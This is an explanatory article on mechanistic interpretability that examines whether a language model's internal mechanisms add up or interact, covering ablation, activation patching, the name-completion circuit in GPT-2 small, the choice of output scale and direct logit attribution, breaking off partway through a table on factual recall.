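# Do a model's internal mechanisms add up or interact? How to test it, and how to attribute behaviour

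## What it means for two mechanisms to add up

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour and try to work out what each one does. A *component* is any part that an analyst can change on its own. A *mechanism* is one or more components that together do an identifiable job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

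The field's basic experiment is to switch a mechanism off, run the model again and take the change in the output as the measure of what the mechanism did. A mechanism can matter a great deal even if removing it changes little, because another mechanism may compensate for the loss.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When a sentence calls for one of two names, three of the model's components copy the right name towards the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's raw score was 2.57 higher than the wrong one's, and that removing all three components changed this lead by only 0.28. On that evidence, the three account for about a ninth of the lead. But eight other components can do much the same job, and removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate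 removals added together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which first mapped this behaviour, had similarly found that the lead fell by 5% without the three components.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. It cautions against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

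*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an older example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break it. If only one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither rock did anything. To catch such cases, an analyst has to remove the two causes together as well as separately, and needs a rule for what the joint result would have been had the two worked independently. The usual rule is to add their separate effects. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, give some reason to expect effects to add.

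### The residual stream, logits and the margin

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. For each token of the prompt, a transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and changes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all previous layers.

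The components that add to the sum are attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

After the last layer the model rescales the stream at the final position and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's *logit*, its raw score before a further step turns scores into probabilities. The *margin* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer. For the names Mary and John,

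margin = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = s · (u_Mary − u_John),

where s is the rescaled stream and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors for the two names. A component that raises both names equally leaves the margin alone, which is one reason why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it over other measures. It is a narrow measure, though. Over more than 100,000 test sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was still only 49%, because other words took the rest.

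The stream is a sum, but the effects of its parts may not sum, because every head and MLP layer also reads the stream. Removing an early component changes the input to later ones, which may change their outputs. McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish the *direct effect* of changing a component, which is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its ordinary value, from the *total effect*, which is the change in the output when later components are allowed to respond.

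### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablating* a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information under study. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead ran the model on sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, averaged each head's output over those sentences, and replaced the head's real output with that average. This keeps the information that the head is outputting a name but removes which name it is.

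*Activation patching* takes the replacement from one particular other prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes it as setting an internal variable to the value it would have had under a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations, the values that its components produce.
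2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

If the third run moves the output from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in the margin by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full restoration and 0 means none.

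The second prompt determines which information a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching into "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" show where the model handles the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence show where it handles the language. Ablation with zeros cannot separate the two because it removes everything the component carried. Analysts also patch in both directions, clean into corrupted (*denoising*) and corrupted into clean (*noising*), and the two can give different results.

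With either method, "removed" is short for "replaced by something else", and the size of the effect depends partly on the replacement.

### The name-completion task

Much of the evidence on how mechanisms combine comes from the behaviour that Wang and colleagues mapped. They call it indirect object identification, or IOI. A prompt introduces two names, repeats one of them, and stops where the other should follow:

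> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is Mary. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the model's version of this rule to 26 attention heads. They worked backwards from the output, but the account below starts from the input. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, and a head "attends" to a token when it draws information from that token's position.

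Nine heads detect the repeated name. The *duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John" and attend to the first. The *induction heads* match the second "John" to information about the first, which *previous-token heads* have already copied onto the word after it ("went"). Both routes produce a signal that John has occurred before, and where.

Four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, here John) bring that signal to the end of the prompt. There it makes the three *name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the components in the opening example) attend less to John. The name movers attend mostly to Mary and copy her name towards the output.

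Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss from confident mistakes. The last group, the eight *backup name movers*, together contribute little in the intact model but take over much of the copying when the name movers are removed.

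Removing one head at a time is a poor way to test this circuit. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that a method changing one head at a time barely detected two of the three name movers, 9.9 and 10.0, although they contributed clearly in pairs.

The task has become the standard test case because people worked out by hand which parts of the model perform it, including some that show up only after a group of heads is removed. *ObserverBench* (2026) and Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, still use the same lists of name movers, backups and negative name movers. The account is good but incomplete, since the 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the full model's margin. It also covers only one tidy behaviour in a model far smaller than current ones. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that fed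 the output directly did not attend to either name.

### The four conditions

Take two mechanisms, A and B, and measure the margin in four runs: with both at work, with A only, with B only, and with neither. The *interaction* is

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither.

The last term, "neither", corrects for the rest of the model, which contributes to the margin in all four runs. Subtracting the two single-mechanism runs removes that contribution twice, and adding "neither" restores it once. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four-run formula, with one component as A and everything that bypasses it as B.

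Suppose the margin is 0 with neither mechanism and 1 with either one alone. If both together give 2, the mechanisms are additive and the interaction is 0. If both give 3, they reinforce each other and the interaction is +1. If both give 1.2, they overlap and the interaction is −0.8. In the extreme form of overlap, as with the two rocks, both together would give 1 and the second mechanism would add nothing. Mueller doubts that this happens often in language models, because when several components push towards the same result, each usually has some measurable effect.

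In practice the analyst starts from the other end, with a working model from which to take things away. The same margins then look like this:

| Case | Both present | Interaction | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Joint-removal excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 3 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Overlapping | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.8 |

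The *joint-removal excess* is the damage from removing both mechanisms minus the sum of the damages from removing each. In the reinforcing case, removing either A or B lowers the margin from 3 to 1, a damage of 2. The separate damages sum to 4, but removing both lowers the margin by only 3, because it started at 3. In the overlapping case, removing either mechanism lowers the margin by only 0.2, because the other still supplies 1. Removing both lowers it by 1.2, three times the sum of the separate damages.

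The reversal is a matter of algebra and holds for any numbers. Removing A costs "both − B only", removing B costs "both − A only", and removing the pair costs "both − neither". Subtract the first two costs from the third and what remains is

−both + A only + B only − neither,

which is the interaction with its sign changed. Joint damage larger than the sum therefore means that the mechanisms overlap. It does not mean that they reinforce each other, although it sounds as if it should.

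Published work labels the sign of the joint-removal excess inconsistently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, calls a positive excess "coupling" and a negative one "redundancy". It therefore describes a value of −1.806 in the model AlphaMed-8B as redundancy between attention heads and MLP neurons, but a negative excess is reinforcement by the definitions above.

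*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same labels for a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. Removing two of its first-layer heads separately reduced performance by a total of 2.244, while removing both together reduced it by 0.732, and the paper calls this pair its most strongly redundant. But the separate removals reduced performance by 1.12 on average, which is more than removing both did. So once one head was gone, removing the other improved performance on average, which would not happen if the heads were spare copies of each other.

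In these cases the damage overlaps, but neither mechanism is a backup for the other. In the same way, cutting either of two links breaks a chain, and cutting both breaks it no further.

Erramilli and Gong and colleagues also work with removals, but treat a positive excess as the result of backups, which agrees with the table. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both signs in one paper. Their interaction for a single component is based on presence, and their cross-interaction between components is based on removal. In the sections below, "interaction" means the presence version and "joint-removal excess" means the removal version, and each figure is labelled with one of these names.

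Even when its sign is right, the number does not identify the cause. The joint effect of two mechanisms can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects because one is a backup for the other, or because one is a *counterweight*, a component that opposes the other's signal and has less to oppose once that signal weakens. The negative name movers are counterweights.

### Three questions that sound alike

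"Do the mechanisms add up?" can mean at least three things, and answering yes in one sense is not evidence that the answer is yes in another.

Adding up can mean that the mechanisms' direct contributions sum to the output. They do so by construction, up to the final rescaling, because the stream is a sum. This holds even when one mechanism's contribution depends on the other, as in the overlapping case. Suppose A always writes 1 to the margin, while B writes 1 if A's signal is missing from the stream and 0.2 if it is present. In the intact model they write 1 and 0.2, which sum to exactly 1.2. The contributions also sum to the margin in each of the other three runs.

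Adding up can also mean that the total effects sum, which is what the four-condition test checks. In the same example they do not. Removing A loses the 1 that A wrote, but B then writes 0.8 more, so the net loss is 0.2. A's importance is therefore 1 if measured by what it writes, but 0.2 if measured by removing it. McGrath and colleagues found that these two measures of a layer's importance correlated poorly in all but the late layers of their 7-billion-parameter model.

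The question may instead be whether the effects of two cues in the prompt sum. To test this, the analyst changes the input and leaves the model alone. Wang and colleagues found that the same four S-inhibition heads pass on two signals about John, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first occurred. They built prompts that kept one signal and reversed the other, and found that both mattered, position more so. Because the same heads carry both signals, perfectly additive effects of the two cues on the margin would not show that any two groups of heads add up.

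The inference also fails in the other direction. A single component might add 2 to the margin when two cues occur together and nothing otherwise. The cues would interact, since neither would have any effect through this component without the other, but the component's output would still be added to the stream like any other term.

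## Choosing the components and the output measure

Whether effects add depends on which components the analyst counts, because two cues can interact even when the component they act through is itself a term in the sum. It also depends on the output measure, because two mechanisms whose effects add exactly in the margin will usually not add in probability. "Additive" therefore describes a model together with a chosen set of components and a chosen measure. An analyst who makes either choice after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer.

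### One program, two lists of variables

Erramilli tested the choice of components on transformers whose workings are known because they were compiled with Tracr. Tracr turns a short program into a transformer and labels the residual-stream coordinates that hold each of the program's variables.

Two of the programs detect the pattern "A followed by B" in strings of As, Bs and Cs. One stores its answer as a number and the other as true or false. A third program, the control, reports a property of the current letter alone. Erramilli ran them on all 243 possible inputs, which gave 1,215 positions to score, and measured how well a weighted sum of variables could predict what each program computed. The measure was R², the share of the variance that a fit explains, on examples not used for fitting.

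With the compiler's full list of variables, the weighted sum fit all three programs perfectly (R² = 1.0). That list includes a finished AB detector, so the sum can just copy it. Erramilli then cut the list to variables that exist before the model has combined the two letters, such as "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B". The weighted sum still fit the control perfectly, but it explained only about half the variance for the AB programs. Adding products of pairs of variables brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit selected the correct product, previous-letter-A times current-letter-B.

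Suppose all nine pairs of letters are equally common. The detector's value is 1 for AB and 0 for the other eight pairs. The best weighted sum predicts 5/9 for AB, 2/9 for the four pairs that meet only one condition, and −1/9 for the four that meet neither. These predictions leave exactly half of the variance unexplained. A weighted sum can't match the detector because it rises for each condition that holds, while the detector stays at 0 until both hold.

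A removal test would show the same dependence. If the mechanisms are the detector's two inputs, removing either one lowers the output by 1 and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is an interaction of +1. Treating the finished detector as a single mechanism leaves only one thing to remove, so the test can't show an interaction.

Erramilli added a write-back test to check whether the model's output depends on the detector, since predicting the detector's value does not show this. Erasing the detector's coordinates from the residual stream just before the output cut the output's R² from 1.00 to about −0.05 in the numeric program and −0.51 in the true-or-false one. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. Here it is an artefact of setting "true" and "false" both to zero, which never happens in a normal run. Erramilli then rebuilt the detector from the shorter list and wrote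 it into the stream. The version made from a weighted sum restored the output's R² only to about 0.55 in both programs, while the version with pair products restored it to 1.00.

The write-back also showed that the reconstruction score was misleading. In the true-or-false program, the weighted sum had reconstructed the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93. Most positions contain no AB, however, and a reconstruction can score well on those while missing the rare cases that matter to the output. Because the write-back edits the very end of the model, it doesn't show whether the rebuilt detector would still work if the edit were made earlier and more layers followed.

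### When two mechanisms count as two

Training does not label a language model's parts, so analysts have to choose how to divide it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes divisions into neurons, features that a second network has learned to extract, circuits of several components, and patterns across many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that none of these is the only correct decomposition, and that analysts should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. Behaviour alone does not determine which decomposition to use. In small controlled networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the model's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

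Erramilli calls the choice of coordinates an experimental hypothesis, which can have more or less support. The claim that two mechanisms are separate is easiest to defend if they respond to different inputs, write different things to the residual stream and share no components.

To check the inputs, the analyst changes one cue and sees whether only one mechanism's activations change. This may reveal that mechanism A affects the output only through mechanism B, which would make them two steps of one route. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish this from a case where A also writes to the output directly and B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets a change in one component reach only one chosen later component.

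Grouping components by their outputs can give a different result. GPT-2 small's three name movers all copy the same name, so it makes sense to treat them as three copies of one mechanism. The S-inhibition heads are a single set of heads that carries two signals about the repeated name, so they count as one mechanism if the components are whole heads but may count as two if the components are directions in activation space.

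Whether mechanisms share components also depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. Two mechanisms that use different neurons in the same MLP layer share a layer but no neurons. Some overlap will also occur by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for attention heads common to sycophancy and lying. It takes the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so two random lists of that size would share about one head on average. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, each list would contain 12.

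Tasks can share a mechanism even when a search returns a different set of heads for each one. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. The sets found for different tasks repeatedly had some heads in common, and the effect of these shared heads carried over from one family of tasks to another.

These decisions change the result of the additivity test. Suppose a detector and a copier together add 2 to the margin, and neither adds anything without the other. If the analyst treats them as one mechanism, it may be additive with everything else in the model. If the analyst treats them as two, they have an interaction of +2. The interaction would be −2 if the two components were spare copies, either of which could supply the full 2. Merging two components hides the interaction between them because the analyst never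 runs the model with only one of them.

Merging can also hide interactions with outsiders. If A consists of parts A1 and A2, the four-run formula gives

interaction(A, B) = interaction(A1, B) with A2 absent + interaction(A2, B) with A1 present.

Values of +0.8 and −0.8 on the right would make A and B look additive, although B interacts with both halves of A.

Groups of this mixed kind occur in practice. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models with about a billion active parameters on recalling which of two people lives in which city. For one of these models, OLMo 1B, the paper selected five heads by their attention pattern. Removing one head at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 percentage points for three of the heads, raised it by 13 points for another and barely changed it for the fifth. The paper recommends testing every head individually. This is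 a good way to find heads that work against each other, but it would miss backups, which only show up when an analyst removes a group.

### How the output scale changes the answer

The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If Mary and John were the only possible continuations, the margin would be exactly the log-odds of Mary, and her probability would be

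p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

Now take two mechanisms that each add 2 to the log-odds, whatever the other is doing. The table starts them from three different baselines.

| Log-odds with neither, one, both | Probability with neither, one, both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
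| −2, 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

Two mechanisms might each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer. If the rest of the model contributes −4, the first mechanism raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second by another 38, so they appear to reinforce each other. If the rest contributes 0, the gains are 38 points and then 10, so they appear to overlap. At −2, both gains are 38 points, so they appear additive. Only the contribution of the rest of the model differs between the three cases.

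A sum of contributions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but a probability cannot. For this reason, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) models right and wrong answers in log-odds, where each contribution multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A contribution of 2, for example, multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. Its effect on probability is not fixed, however. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

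Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in a real model. They pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards answering yes-or-no questions in the style of a given personality in two ways: by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and by adding a vector to the model's activations. Their formula for the log-odds is

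log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the added vector, N is the number of examples, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula has no term in which m and N multiply each other. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting. In probability, though, a small change in either m or N could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

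This is good evidence for additivity in log-odds, but the formula describes averages over many prompts and held only for moderate values of m. A correlation of 0.98 also leaves room for a small interaction. And the formula describes how a prompt combines with an added vector, not how two of the model's own mechanisms combine.

The model's architecture is one reason to prefer the margin. A component writes a vector to a running sum, so it can easily add a fixed amount to the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that it cannot easily multiply the margin by 1.5 or add exactly 20 points to a probability, because it would have to adjust to what every other component had written. They note that there are exceptions, since some components do respond to the current margin.

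The margin can also rise when a patch merely damages the model, because the model typically gives the wrong answer a high logit in a corrupted run and the damage lowers it. Two such patches could even look like overlapping mechanisms, since each moves the margin towards zero and, after the first, there is little distance left for the second to move it. Looking at the two logits separately exposes the problem, because the right answer's logit will not have risen.

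### Accuracy, log-probability and distance

Accuracy only measures whether the right answer came first, so the same two mechanisms can look different depending on the baseline. With a baseline of −3, the model in the table is right only when both mechanisms are present, which looks like pure reinforcement. With a baseline of −1, either mechanism is enough, so they look like redundant copies. With a baseline of +1, the model is always right, and neither mechanism seems to do anything. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model in which contributions add exactly: patching in one component can be enough to flip a decision even when removing any single component is not.

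*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found real effects that did not show up in accuracy. On a number-comparison task, removing five heads from OLMo 1B lowered the margin by 2.0 but left accuracy almost unchanged. The paper recommends reporting both margin and accuracy.

Its results also contain a ceiling effect. On the city task, removing any one of five heads from another model, Pythia 1B, raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, and removing all five raised it by 37, from 49% to 86%. The five separate gains total at least 65 points, but accuracy could rise by only 51, so the paper's claim that group effects are roughly the sum of individual ones cannot hold here. Accuracy would have shown overlap however the heads worked, and only the margin could show whether they really overlap.

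A floor in the output measure causes similar trouble. Zhang and Nanda warn that researchers who measure probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If a corrupted prompt has already pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, such a component can barely lower it further.

Log-probability has no floor, but it flattens out as the probability approaches 1. Two mechanisms that each raise the log-odds by a fixed amount therefore always appear to overlap when measured in log-probability, which is why every entry in the table's last column is negative.

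Probability and log-probability also depend on the rest of the vocabulary, so they change when a mechanism raises both names' logits equally. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on the name-completion task. If the two names were the only options, its average margin between them would correspond to a probability of about 97%.

Other measures record how far the whole output distribution moves. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Gong and colleagues use a related measure, which weights each change in the logits by how much it matters to the model's normal output. Such measures can detect changes nobody thought to look for, but they do not record direction. Suppose removing A lowers the margin by 1, removing B raises it by 1, and nothing else changes. Removing both leaves the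 output unchanged, so the joint distance is zero while the separate distances are positive. The joint-removal excess is then negative, which looks like reinforcement, even though the effects on the margin add exactly.

Effects in the same direction are no safer. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If removing A and removing B each shift the logits by the same small amount, and the shifts add, removing both gives about four times the divergence of either one. Subtracting the two separate divergences leaves a positive excess, and the pair looks like mechanisms that back each other up. The algebra for any squared distance is

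|a + b|² − |a|² − |b|² = 2a·b,

where a and b are the two shifts as vectors. For shifts that add, the excess therefore measures only whether they point the same way. An ordinary distance, without the square, has the opposite bias: the distance for a sum can never exceed the sum of the distances, so additive shifts never give a positive excess. Studies that measure how far a cue in the prompt moves the output distribution have the same problem.

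The choice of measure may matter less for finding components than for testing whether their effects add. *Weight Patching* (2026) mapped the heads and neurons important to one task in Llama-3.1-8B, using both KL divergence and the similarity of internal vectors, and got nearly identical maps. Zhang and Nanda found a larger difference between measures when they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Their ratio, which captures how strongly the effects favoured the subject's last token, was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the margin. Two measures can rank every component identically and still differ on whether the components' effects add, because stretching part of a scale preserves the order of its values but not the gaps between them.

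### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have met this problem too. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which recall falls faster in the first condition than in the second. The researcher measures the probability of recall but wants to know about the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew several rising curves that could link the two. Depending on the curve, the same four data points meant that the information decayed faster, equally fast or more slowly in the first condition.

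A monotone rescaling is any change of scale that keeps larger values larger. For two mechanisms, it is easy to see when one will make the effects add. Suppose A raises the output both with and without B, and B raises it both with and without A. The "both" run then has the highest value of the four. Leave the other three values alone and move "both" to

A only + B only − neither.

Margins of 0, 1, 1 and 1.2 look like overlap, but changing the scale so that 1.2 becomes 2 removes the interaction without changing the order of the values. Moving 3 to 2 does the same for the reinforcing values 0, 1, 1 and 3. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, stress that additivity is just as fragile, since rescaling can turn it into an interaction.

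No monotone rescaling of the output can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. If A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, those two effects will still have opposite signs after rescaling, so they can't be equal. The two first-layer heads of the particle-physics transformer probably interact this way, because removing both did less damage than removing one did on average. If each removal did some damage by itself, at least one head helped while the other was working and did harm once the other was removed.

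Some interactions fall between these cases because A has an effect in one condition and exactly none in the other. Strictly speaking, no monotone rescaling can remove them, since rescaling cannot make two equal values differ. Wagenmakers and colleagues call them "borderline nonremovable", because an apparent absence of effect may only mean that the measure has hit its ceiling or floor. Suzy and Billy's rocks are an example because "broken" is a yes-or-no measure, and the forces of the two rocks could still add.

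Clear reversals seem to be rare in published work. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 statistically significant interactions from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were clear reversals, 42 were borderline, and a rescaling could remove the other 20. In *The monotonic linear model*, Dunn and Anderson (2024) have since proposed a statistical test of whether a rescaling can remove an interaction.

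Interpretability researchers are better placed than psychologists because they can observe a language model's logits directly, whereas psychologists cannot observe the quantity behind the recall score. Loftus notes that the difficulty disappears when the function linking the two scales is fully specified, because the researcher can then convert the data and analyse them on the scale of interest. Researchers must still choose which scale matters, and Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is always a single proper one. In their example of a 100 km drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. A driver may have good reason to care about either speed or time.

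### Choosing and reporting a measure

For a question about how mechanisms combine inside a model, the margin is the best default. For a question about how often a model will give a wrong or harmful answer, probability or accuracy may be the right scale, even though interactions on it partly reflect the baseline. A few habits make the result easier to trust:

1. Write down the components, the output measure, the prompts and the intended use before removing anything. Erramilli recommends declaring all of these in advance, along with the size of the intervention.
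2. Report the output in all four runs as well as the interaction, so that readers can see the baseline and look for a reversal. Give the two logits behind each margin too.
3. Repeat the analysis on a second scale, such as probability. If the sign of the interaction changes, the finding holds only for the scale that produced it.
4. Compare prompts with low, middling and high baselines. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest this for human subjects, and it helps to separate a real interaction from a ceiling or floor.
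5. Pair any distance measure with a signed one.
6. Calculate the interaction for each prompt before averaging. Even a reversal is secure only for the numbers compared, and one that appears in averages may vanish if the analyst rescales each prompt's output first.
7. Try a coarser and a finer division of the model, and report any interaction that appears in only one of them together with the division that produced it.

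## Adding up direct contributions to the output

*Direct logit attribution* splits an answer's logit, or the difference between two answers' logits, into the direct contributions of each component. It uses a single run of the intact model. Researchers have used it to argue that language models recall facts by adding up several weak contributions.

### A share for each component

The calculation has three steps:

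1. Run the model and store the vector that each attention head and MLP layer adds to the residual stream at the last position. Together with the last token's starting encoding, these vectors sum to the final stream.
2. Record σ, the number by which the final normalisation layer divides that stream.
3. Divide each component's vector by σ and take its dot product with the difference between the two answers' output vectors.

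For a component that writes the vector c, this gives

share of c = c · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ.

To calculate a share of a single logit, analysts use u_Mary in place of the difference. The normalisation layer also subtracts the stream's mean and applies learned weights and constants. These steps don't complicate the calculation, because analysts can fold them into neighbouring layers, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

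The division is harder to handle because σ, the standard deviation of the stream, depends on every component at once. Direct logit attribution treats σ as a constant, fixed at its value in the run being analysed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this leaves that run's result unchanged.

Suppose the stream holds only two numbers and three components write to it. A writes (2, 0), B writes (1, 0) and C writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4). For simplicity, let σ be the length of this vector, which is 5, and let u_Mary − u_John be (5, 0). A's share is 2 × 5 / 5 = 2, B's is 1 and C's is 0, so the margin is 3.

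### How normalisation couples the contributions

Removing A from this example leaves a stream of (1, 4). Its length is 4.12, so B's contribution grows from 1 to 1.21 and the output falls by 1.79 instead of 2. The table includes the other removals, and its last column shows the loss when the analyst *freezes* the scale, that is, holds σ at its original value of 5.

| Removed | Remaining stream | σ | Margin | Loss of margin | Loss with σ frozen |
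|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 1.21 | 1.79 | 2 |
| B | (2, 4) | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 1 |
| A and B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |

Neither A nor B uses the other's output, yet removing both causes a loss 0.45 greater than the two separate losses combined. This positive joint-removal excess comes entirely from the normalisation, and freezing the scale brings it to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how, more generally, removing a component shrinks the stream, and the normalisation then amplifies everything that remains, which partly makes up for the loss.

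C has a share of zero, but removing it raises the margin by 2. Real models contain neurons like this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which write large vectors in directions that barely affect any logit. They affect the output mainly by enlarging the stream, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. For six such neurons in GPT-2 small, freezing the scale made the effect of ablation much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. The paper also found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

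How much the coupling matters therefore depends on the component. Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's share of a single token's logit in GPT-2 small with the effect of subtracting the head's vector from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 passages of text, the two differed by an average of 49% of the size of the effect. The error might be smaller for the margin between two answers, because a change of scale moves both logits. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) patched the direct paths from ten neurons to the output as a group, and the result matched the sum of the ten separate patches.

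Normalisation is also only one source of coupling. Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of σ, which cut the 49% discrepancy to zero. But attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching by assuming that effects are linear, was no more accurate than before the retraining when they tested it on 480 name-completion prompts. Its errors therefore probably came from other non-linear parts of the model.

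Gong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name movers while freezing the scale of every normalisation layer, the backups still showed 81% of their usual growth in importance, so rescaling can explain at most a modest part of the backups' compensation.

An analyst can run a removal with σ frozen and again with σ recomputed to see how much of the result comes from the normalisation. The recomputed result describes what the model would do, since a real model always recomputes σ.

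### The factual-recall study

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) made the first detailed case for addition in a language model. They worked mainly on the open model Pythia-2.8B and wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations. A typical prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest.

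Such a prompt contains two clues, the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation ("is in the country of"). Both suggest Italy, but the subject also suggests Rome and ruins, and the relation also suggests Spain and Egypt. Chughtai and colleagues tracked the logits of all these words, whereas earlier work had mostly tracked only the right answer and one competitor.

They measured each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. A component that raises every country's logit equally therefore counts towards Italy, even though it doesn't change the margin between Italy and Spain. They criticise the usual analysis of the name-completion task because the margin between Mary and John shows how the model picks the right name, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

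They also split each attention head's share by source. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its share divides into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 added 0.397 to "basketball" from the subject and 1.026 from the relation. These sum to its total of 1.427, apart from a remainder of 0.004. The relation's part alone would have put "games" first with 1.082, but with both parts "basketball" led "games" by 1.427 to 1.354.

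The split gave a rule for classifying heads. For a given relation, a *subject head* is one whose average share from the subject is more than ten times its share from the relation. A *relation head* has the opposite ratio, and every other head is *mixed*. Chughtai and colleagues call these boundaries somewhat arbitrary. With the MLP layers, this makes four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it raises | Share of the right answer's logit |
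|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, relevant or not | 18% |
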